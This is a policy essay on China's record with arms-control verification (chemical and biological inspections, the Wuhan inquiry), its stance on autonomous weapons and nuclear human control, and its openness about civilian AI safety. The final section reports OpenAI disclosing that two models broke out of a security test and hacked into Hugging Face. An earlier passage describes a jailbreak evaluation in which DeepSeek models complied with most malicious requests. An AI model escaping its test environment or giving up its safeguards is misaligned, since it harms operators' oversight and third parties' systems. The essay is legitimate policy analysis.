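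The United States has had grounds to request an inspection of China but has not done so. In recent annual compliance reports, the State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance with the treaty because of Chinese military research on toxins and on drugs that act on the nervous system. A request might expose intelligence sources, and a search that found nothing would repeat the embarrassment of 1993. Some of this research may also leave little for inspectors to find, since small quantities of these substances can have legitimate medical uses.

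China has also opposed giving the inspectors new powers. In June 2018 a majority of voting members authorised the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, where its teams had previously established only whether an attack had happened. China and 23 other countries voted against this, and China then voted against the OPCW's budget five years running because the budget funded the new work. Its foreign ministry argues that the treaty does not provide for a team to identify those responsible. China's objection is consistent with its insistence on the agreed text, but it also helped to protect a government that had deceived the inspectors. By November 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, and the OPCW still had 19 unresolved questions about it.

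### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. China joined it in 1984, and it had 189 members at the end of 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China and the other four permanent members have a veto.

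Biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical ones. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample within days, so a government does not need a stockpile that inspectors could count. The laboratory can use equipment that also makes vaccines, and then sterilise everything.

In September 1994 a conference of members ordered negotiations to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments negotiated over a protocol from 1995 to 2001. The draft would have required declarations of the most relevant laboratories and factories, visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations. China supported a binding protocol. As in the chemical talks, it wanted safeguards against abusive investigations and protection for commercial and military secrets. It also joined other developing countries in asking for fewer restrictions on exports of biological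 technology. Western governments saw this request as a threat to their controls on dangerous equipment.

The United States ended the effort in July 2001, when its negotiator announced that Washington could not support the draft even with changes. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would expose American biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) concludes that the world has since wasted two decades.

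American officials used much the same argument that Chinese officials use about nuclear weapons, even though the United States led the world in biotechnology. A strong country can also fear inspection if it has more to hide or more for others to copy, which weakens the claim that only the weaker side loses from openness. Washington reasonably doubted that the protocol would be effective, since a laboratory can easily hide weapons work, but critics of the US rejection could answer that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier.

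China still calls for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". It gives up little by taking this position while the United States opposes such a protocol. The chemical inspections make China's call more credible, but the white paper does not specify which laboratories inspectors could enter or what they could examine.

The State Department has also raised doubts about China's compliance with the biological treaty. It believes that China once had a biological weapons programme and says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it. China denies having had such a programme. The department is also concerned about work at Chinese military medical institutes that could have both peaceful and military uses. The treaty has no inspectors, so neither government can prove its case. An inspection protocol might have helped, though it could not easily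 have established what happened decades ago.

Members set up a new working group in December 2022 to discuss compliance, verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty. They asked it to finish before their next review conference, due by 2027, and by the end of 2025 if possible. The group works by consensus, so any country can block a result. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but he did not mention a protocol or inspectors.

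Chinese diplomats have promoted voluntary measures. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recommended the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists, and announced a workshop with Malaysia on carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention in Southeast Asia. These measures may improve laboratory safety, but they do not let anyone check for weapons. The convention still had no verification system in 2026.

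### Access to Wuhan

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 tested China's attitude to inspections outside any arms control treaty. In April 2020 the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the World Health Organization (WHO) powers like those of weapons inspectors to investigate outbreaks. China reacted angrily to Australia's call for an inquiry and later restricted several Australian exports. It did agree to a joint study, and in early 2021 international scientists spent four weeks in Wuhan, where they visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the market linked to early cases.

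A joint report by a WHO-convened team and Chinese scientists judged it "extremely unlikely" that Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident. The head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further study. When the WHO proposed a second phase in July 2021, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan, a Chinese vice-minister of health rejected it as arrogance towards science. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the laboratories' work and safety conditions.

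Chinese officials replied that they had shared what they could, that patient data were private, and that scientists should look for the virus's origin in other countries too. Some of this is fair, since the Trump administration had blamed China before any investigation and could have used the findings to demand compensation. But the missing data would have helped test explanations that didn't involve a laboratory as well as those that did. By withholding the data, China made its own account harder to believe, just as its silence about its warheads encourages high estimates of how many it has.

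### The conditions for saying yes

The WHO is a multilateral body to which China belongs, so its refusal in 2021 shows that international inspectors alone are not enough. Five conditions were present together when China accepted chemical inspections:

- **Equal rules.** American, Japanese and Chinese plants have the same duties, and inspectors choose sites by published criteria.
- **A multilateral body.** The inspectors work for the OPCW, where China has a vote, and not for a rival government.
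- **Mostly civilian sites.** Nearly all the declared sites are ordinary factories, and the military ones handle small quantities for defensive research.
- **Protection of secrets.** Managed access and confidentiality rules limit what inspectors can learn about anything else.
- **A benefit of its own.** China gained secure trade in chemicals and help in making Japan clean up its weapons.

Chinese experts' views fit this pattern. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* reports a consensus among them that verification is an integral part of arms control treaties, but they may reject a measure as a separate act of transparency even if they would accept it in a binding agreement. A treaty obliges both sides to open up and sets in advance what inspectors may ask for.

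It is harder to tell which of the conditions China needs. The test-ban treaty would allow inspectors into a nuclear test site, so China may not need inspections to be limited to civilian sites if the other safeguards are strong, though it has never had to admit inspectors under that treaty. The Yinhe search met hardly any of the conditions. It singled out one Chinese ship on American evidence, and China agreed only under heavy pressure and with Saudi officials in charge. In Wuhan, China faced an inquiry into events in one city, with no treaty to limit the questions and a serious risk of blame.

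The low military stakes may have mattered as much as any of the five. China had no declared chemical arsenal to protect, and it has not yet accepted regular inspection of any weapon it relies on.

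## Statements of principle on military AI

China has explained at length how armed forces should use AI but disclosed little about what its own forces are building. No treaty limits military AI or provides for inspections, so the evidence consists of votes, signatures and promises.

The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons, which SIPRI describes as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

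### A ban on use

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners at the talks reported that the delegation "stressed that [the ban] is limited to use only", which would leave every country free to develop and build them. On the day of the announcement, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

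The two announcements are consistent. In 1925, governments banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production, and several kept large stocks in case an enemy used it first. But a ban on use gives inspectors nothing to look for in peacetime. Inspectors can visit factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it also forbids making and keeping the weapons. China's proposal covered only use, so it left out the part of a ban that outsiders could most easily check.

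### Five conditions at once

A few days before the announcement, China had submitted a position paper to the same talks with a very narrow definition of the weapons in question, as Lawfare reported. It repeated the definition in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), where it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon must have all five of these features:

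| Feature | China's definition | How a weapon could fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | It carries only cameras or a jammer |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | A person approves the target |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | An operator can call it off |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | It attacks only tanks |
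| Evolution | It learns and gains abilities beyond human expectations | Its software stays fixed |

A drone that picks out and attacks tanks without human approval, but turns back if its operator signals it to, is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. China's ban would not cover it, because it has at most two of the five features that define a banned weapon.

Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions for a ban, since nobody could stop it from killing their own soldiers. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would mainly outlaw weapons that no commander could lawfully use. Some weapons also fall between China's two categories. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A drone that attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled is therefore not acceptable, but it does not meet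 all the conditions for a ban.

China's reasons for proposing such a narrow ban have some merit. It argues that autonomy in only part of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and hinder peaceful uses of the same technology. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and hardly anyone wants to prohibit them. But for every weapon outside the ban, China would let each country choose its own safeguards and decide how to apply them, which is the same standard it applies to nuclear transparency.

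China has suggested the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a model. The protocol bans using or transferring these weapons but not developing them, and it does not provide for inspections.

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's definition does not cover many of the systems it is developing, and that it leaves particular room for weapons that a person supervises without approving each attack. China is legally required to review whether new weapons comply with the laws of war, but it reveals very little about these reviews. Mako says the other major powers are not much more open, so each government is largely left to judge its own compliance.

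### Promises in official papers

In December 2021 China presented a position paper on military AI to a CCW review conference. Its ambassador, Li Song, said that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Such a rule would mostly constrain whichever country was ahead, and China evidently had the United States in mind. Nobody could verify compliance, because the rule depends on a government's motives for using AI.

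China's State Council Information Office went further in the 2025 white paper, promising that people would bear ultimate responsibility for the use of force, that "all relevant weapons systems" would be under human control, and that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race".

The first two promises are close to what most governments say. The third is hard to interpret, since the same paragraph commits China to modernising its forces with AI in line with worldwide military trends and its own security needs. In the white paper, China makes a nearly identical promise about nuclear weapons, ruling out a race in spending, quantity or scale, although its stockpile had more than doubled in ten years. Chinese officials evidently do not regard a rapid build-up as a race if they think national security requires it. Foreign governments would therefore be unwise to read the AI promise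 as a limit on what China will build.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China both joined a call for responsible military use of AI in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague.

GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries attending the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", which included a pledge to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The United States supported the blueprint, but this time China did not. The White House had already disclosed that China was refusing to commit on the subject.

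Two months later, in November 2024, Xi made much the same commitment to President Biden. Meeting in Peru, the two leaders agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) traces this agreement back to the two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva that May. The dispute over Taiwan that had stopped the nuclear arms control talks in July did not prevent the agreement, probably because neither leader wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war and a statement of principle required no concessions from either.

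It is less clear why China agreed with Biden to a commitment it had declined to make in Seoul. It may prefer a statement between equals to a document drafted mainly by American allies. It may also have held the commitment back for a leaders' meeting, where it would be worth more.

The agreement covers only the decision to fire. AI could still filter radar data, judge whether missiles were approaching and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. Sun, who works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two sides should also consider AI's benefits. But a leader who has to respond to a warning before the missiles land would have a few minutes to overrule the AI's recommendation, and might have no independent information to judge it by.

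Neither country can check the other's compliance. The evidence would be in the software and networks that carry warnings and launch orders, and a government that opened those to inspectors would show its rival how to attack them. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left. Satellites can't help, because a missile looks the same whether or not a computer can launch it.

Human control over ordinary weapons would be just as hard to check. Press investigations have reported that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If ten officers split these decisions, each would have 36 seconds per decision, while 100 officers would each have six minutes. A government could describe either arrangement as human control, and an observer counting the strikes could not tell which one it was using.

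Only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported. Neither the United States nor China signed. Of the three summit texts, China joined only the first and the United States the first two. Washington's move toward China's position makes it harder to treat reluctance to sign such texts as peculiar to China.

### Geneva in November 2026

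China has long said that it supports a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but only at the right time. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs favoured negotiations "when the conditions are mature". Mako takes this to mean that governments must first agree on what the weapons are and which of them the rules would cover. The phrase resembles the one China uses for joining nuclear disarmament. In November 2025, 156 countries at the United Nations voted for a resolution urging faster work on an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

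In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a consensus report on the elements of a possible agreement, including a description of the weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. The members had therefore settled, at least in outline, one of the points China had been waiting on. At a meeting to prepare for the November conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chinese delegate welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important paragraphs out at the last minute. The Americans wanted several more years of expert work, along with what they described as a transparency measure, voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the laws of war to these weapons. China had suggested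 something similar in 2022, when it proposed case studies and workshops on reducing risks.

Before the November conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. A less ambitious proposal, to finish a binding protocol by 2028, had majority support early in the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it was weakened on the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still called for members to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed to draw up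 this instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding.

Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, blames both Moscow and Washington. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately stalling but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The United States still resisted a binding treaty, although it told the conference that Xi and Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

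The Guardian listed China among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). This is more favorable than an abstention, but the phrase covered a wide range of views. The list also included European and NATO states, and the same report named France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. China ran little risk by supporting a protocol that Russia was certain to block. A better test will come when members decide what the instrument should prohibit, and China can either keep its five conditions or accept a wider ban.

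### The resemblance to no-first-use

Like its no-first-use pledge, China's promises about AI weapons concern how a country will use a weapon and leave it free to decide what to build. China responds to doubts about either kind of promise by proposing to make it legally binding. In 2026, *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian* suggested that if Washington questioned the credibility of no-first-use, the nuclear powers could negotiate a treaty on it. A treaty would make breaking the promise more embarrassing, but it would not by itself help anyone detect preparations to break it.

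Promises of human control are harder to judge than a no-first-use pledge. The use of a nuclear weapon would be obvious, even if countries disagreed about who had fired first, but a drone strike may leave no sign of whether a person approved it. Foreign analysts can also look at where China stores its warheads for clues about its nuclear plans. For drones, they would have to rely on weaker evidence from exercises, such as how many operators control a swarm or whether it keeps attacking after someone jams its radio link. Even that would show only that the drones could act alone, an ability an army might keep in reserve.

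The US and Chinese governments both accept the principle of human control. Washington has refused a mutual no-first-use pledge for decades, but it reached an agreement with Beijing on nuclear weapons and AI within months of their first official talks on AI.

### What Chinese specialists want next

Sun expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces to be "difficult to achieve in the near term", because these forces are sensitive, verification is hard and the two governments distrust each other. He recommends building on the 2024 agreement before attempting detailed military talks. Britain, France and Russia could adopt the agreement's principle, and unofficial experts could discuss extending it to other strategic weapons. Governments could also examine each step in the decision to use a nuclear weapon and agree on where AI would be too dangerous.

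Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, put more weight on trust in November 2025. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and wanted each side to mark out the areas where cooperation was impossible. Exchanges could then begin on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety practices. By 2026 Xiao no longer wanted to wait for general trust.

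The most detailed proposals come from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, published in May 2026, Jiang took the white paper's new chapter on space, cyberspace and AI as a sign that China would be more active in arms control for these technologies. Jiang wants Beijing and Washington to promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, including by corrupting its data. Jiang also wants them to stop putting nuclear weapons on unmanned craft, starting with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. China could then discuss the dangers of AI with Pakistan while the United States did so with India.

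The proposal on unmanned craft looks the easiest to check, because it concerns hardware that a country has to test and deploy. It would still be hard to tell from a distance what an underwater drone was carrying. Jiang concedes that the list falls "far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances" but considers it better than doing nothing.

Jiang also reports that some Chinese experts argue no-first-use makes AI less dangerous, because a country that intends to wait until it has been attacked has less need for machines that speed up its decisions. This is persuasive as long as China plans to wait. If it is moving towards launching on warning, as American intelligence agencies believe, its commanders will have the same reasons as American commanders to hand more of the work to computers.

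### How Chinese military writers saw their own forces

Chinese military writers were less confident about AI than official papers suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the armed forces wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry researchers wrote 16.

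Many of the writers thought China was behind the United States. They worried that its forces had poor sensors, badly managed data and inadequate testing standards, and would lose communications in a major war. Many also feared that unreliable AI would kill civilians, hit friendly troops or escalate a conflict. Others were more hopeful. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals.

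Both moods help explain why China wanted to ban use but not development. A country would not want a rule that could keep it behind or take away its chance to overtake a rival. The fears about unreliable systems suggest that China also has an interest in the kind of exchanges both governments have proposed. An army with weak testing standards could gain from them, though it would have to reveal some of its weaknesses.

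Bresnick warns that the writers may not have known about the most secret projects and may have censored themselves. He also counted recommendations for future work as evidence of current problems, because open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career in China. The articles predate the rapid spread of large language models, so they are a poor guide to how far behind China's forces are now.

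## Openness about civilian AI safety

Chinese companies publish a lot about the AI they build for civilian use. Some release complete models for anyone to download, and Chinese researchers write openly about how such systems might deceive people or escape control. China's armed forces disclose almost nothing comparable about the AI in their weapons.

This civilian openness takes four forms, which reach different people:

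| Form | Who sees it | What a foreign government can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and technical papers | Anyone | What a released model can do |
| Safety research | Anyone | Whether a published test gives the same result again |
| Rules and registration | Anyone can read the rules, but the files go to the state | Whether a service is on the public list |
| International meetings and reports | Other governments and experts | What China has signed |

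### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. DeepSeek also released a paper on R1's training methods, and the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September.

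Papers like these let outsiders check some of a developer's claims. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per fragment, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek also reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage. Each chip would therefore have averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second, around a third of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large training run. The published figures are consistent with each other, but they leave out DeepSeek's earlier experiments and do not show how many chips it owned.

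Published weights let outsiders test Chinese models more directly. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek models. When its testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result was embarrassing for DeepSeek, but American officials didn't need anyone's permission to obtain it, whereas they have never been able to test a Chinese warhead.

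In nuclear affairs China states its intentions and hides its capabilities. Open weights do the reverse, since they show what a model can do and almost nothing about what its makers want. The old fear about targets doesn't apply either, because a rival who downloads a model leaves the original where it was. (The rival may still copy its methods or find its flaws.)

However, companies choose what to release. Alibaba released the weights of many of its Qwen models in 2025, but not those of its largest, Qwen3-Max. Outsiders also can't tell from an open model whether its maker has finished a better one without announcing it.

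### Safety research and company promises

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) says that research on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, has deep roots in the United States but is newer in China. *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, found that Chinese output of technical papers on the subject had more than doubled in a year. That is good evidence of interest but weaker evidence about the models people use, because a university can publish a test that no company runs.

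The most detailed Chinese work on dangerous capabilities came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, which published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be released or developed further until its makers have dealt with the danger. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and published the results. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons.

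A foreign government would want results like these, although models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date. The laboratory also does not make China's most widely used models, and the companies that do have mostly published less about such dangers.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to publish a framework for staying below it by the next summit, in February 2025. Zhipu did not publish one in time. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed separate commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for safety and to be more transparent, but they did not name a level of danger at which they would stop,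 so it would be difficult to show that a company had broken its promise.

DeepSeek disclosed more than most in its Nature paper. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's own filtering system added. But someone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters. Most of the tests also concerned harmful answers and provided little evidence about whether a model could evade its operators.

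Company leaders are surprisingly frank about their ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers it "a very plain idea" that AI should improve itself. Such remarks give foreign governments some idea of where Chinese research is heading, but not of what precautions accompany it.

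### Files for the state

China regulates AI more closely than any other country and, in Sheehan's view, has done so without dramatically slowing innovation. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024, but not the safety assessments.

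A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them to do with content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable when the failures are rude or inaccurate replies, but it would be too high if they were instructions for growing a pathogen. Companies are also supposed to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but the standard doesn't set a pass mark for any of these.

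Sheehan explains that the early rules were meant to protect existing controls on information. Regulators have since applied the same tools to the labelling of AI-generated content and to companion chatbots, and are beginning to write safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names risks including criminal misuse and loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance, praised the framework in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (2026) but said that many countries know little of China's work in this area.

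The main gap in registration is that the 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before any of these rules required it to file anything.

### Meetings and a new organisation

China was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and called for more transparency from the companies building them. China attended the Seoul summit six months later but did not join the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. A Chinese nominee also sat on the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, a review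 of the evidence by experts from many countries.

Beijing has since put more effort into projects of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called on countries to test for risks and share information about threats, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the organization's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters are in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

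Official Chinese writers describe the new body as a response to the Global South's demand for a share in AI and a say in its rules. Such a body may well be worth having, but this role is different from carrying out inspections, as the OPCW does.

### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article by Qing Yuan on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

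The phrase refers to the idea that self-improving AI might quickly become far more capable. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the original words, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The stronger reading seems right, because the article also describes advanced agents as evolving by themselves in ways that existing tests cannot predict.

Observers disagree about whether the warning signals a change of policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but it can also be read as the journal's own opinion. It appeared three days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, which invites speculation about the timing. Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and later that month a commentary on Qiushi's website said that more and more people regard loss of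 control as a real risk.

The case against reading the warning as policy is stronger. The warning takes up one sentence of a long article, after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Xi's article in the same issue was about the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's notice (2026). The journal's website covered the subject again on 27 November, repeating the recommendations almost word for word but leaving out the threat to survival. An essay in People's Daily on 1 December mentioned systems going out of control but not human extinction.

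Other officials have different priorities. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, which put social stability first and did not mention extinction. The essay listed six dangers, including one to the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). In June, a contributor to Red Flag Manuscript, another Party journal, argued that AI is only a tool and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement.

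The Party evidently allows its writers to discuss the danger and has not settled on one view of it. Qing Yuan's article blames export controls for the loss of trust between the major powers. It does not call for slower development, though an American reader might expect it to. It proposes that cooperation begin with less sensitive matters such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, which is a very cautious start if Chinese leaders do fear for human survival.

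### Permission to publish

China's openness about its models has depended on the government leaving companies alone, and that may be changing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters.

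AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the rules was to prevent misuse.

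So the draft does not change the existing record of openness, but it gives officials more say over additions to it. The ministry's reason is a serious one. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and if a future model could help terrorists make a weapon, publishing it would be reckless, however transparent. Access through an interface would be safer and would still let foreigners test the model's behaviour. But they could not remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and the company could cut off their access at any time.

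### Why the army is different

One explanation for the contrast with military AI is that China benefits from being open about civilian AI. Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that open models draw foreign developers and the Global South closer to China, and compares this to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. The theory explains why Chinese companies give away the weights of good models while trying to win users from better-known American rivals, and why Alibaba might hold back its best. An army has no similar reason to publish its targeting software, because doing so would gain it no customers. If Di is right, openness should shrink when a model becomes more valuable as a secret, and the October draft looks like an early sign of that.

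Commercial advantage is a weaker explanation for the conferences and the papers on deception. One reason for them is that Chinese officials treat civilian AI safety as a matter of development and global governance. A July 2026 commentary on Qiushi's website called AI an international public good and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Discussing safety in that setting makes China look responsible without revealing military secrets.

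The framing also affects which kinds of openness Chinese specialists will accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange safety incidents and testing methods, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai insists on a mutual exchange, rejects assessment under rules that Washington alone has written, and warns against using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models. But a framing may just as easily reflect an interest as shape policy. Chen's essay treats the same technology as a threat to national security, and when that view prevails, China will probably disclose less.

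The third possibility is that openness depends on the type of institution. Companies, universities and civilian ministries produce nearly all the disclosures described here, while the armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission and have their own secrecy rules. This must be much of the explanation, and it isn't unique to China, since the American military doesn't publish its models either. But there are exceptions on both sides. The internet regulator is civilian but keeps its files closed, and military researchers wrote many of the journal articles on AI's weaknesses that Bresnick collected. Military institutions are secretive by default, but a treaty can override that, as the OPCW's visit to a Chinese military laboratory showed.

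Commercial interest therefore seems to be the best explanation for the open weights, and institutional separation seems to best explain the silence about weapons. The language of development explains less by itself, though it has made it easier for Chinese officials to attend meetings on AI safety than meetings on nuclear arms.

### What another government could rely on

A foreign government can rely on what it learns from an open-weight model more than on almost anything China has said about its nuclear forces. It can run and repeat its own tests, and Beijing cannot withdraw the evidence. But the evidence covers only one finished model. If two governments agreed not to train models above a certain level of capability without agreed safeguards, open weights would expose a violation only if the violator released the model. The Chinese register would also miss the violation if the company kept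 the model for its own use.

The state's files could help fill that gap. Beijing can already demand test results from companies, so it could pass some of them to other governments without building a new system. Those governments would then have to trust Beijing to choose and report the results honestly. The People's Daily essay favours sharing information about risks across borders, provided this protects national security and development interests, and leaves China to decide when that condition is met. China attaches much the same reservation to nuclear transparency.

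Sheehan thinks a more modest benefit is achievable. Without any information, leaders in each country will assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win. A detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards, even if its promises remain doubtful. American officials would gain some confidence in their counterparts' understanding, but not in their intentions, and would still be far from verification.

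Disclosing an accident would be a harder test of China's openness than anything it has published so far. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Qiushi's website cited the incident as proof that America neglects AI safety, which it could do only because OpenAI had admitted what happened. After a similar accident, a Chinese company would have to decide whether to disclose it and risk the same criticism from abroad, and the government might well make that decision for it.

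## Military-civil fusion and the problem of telling civilian from military AI

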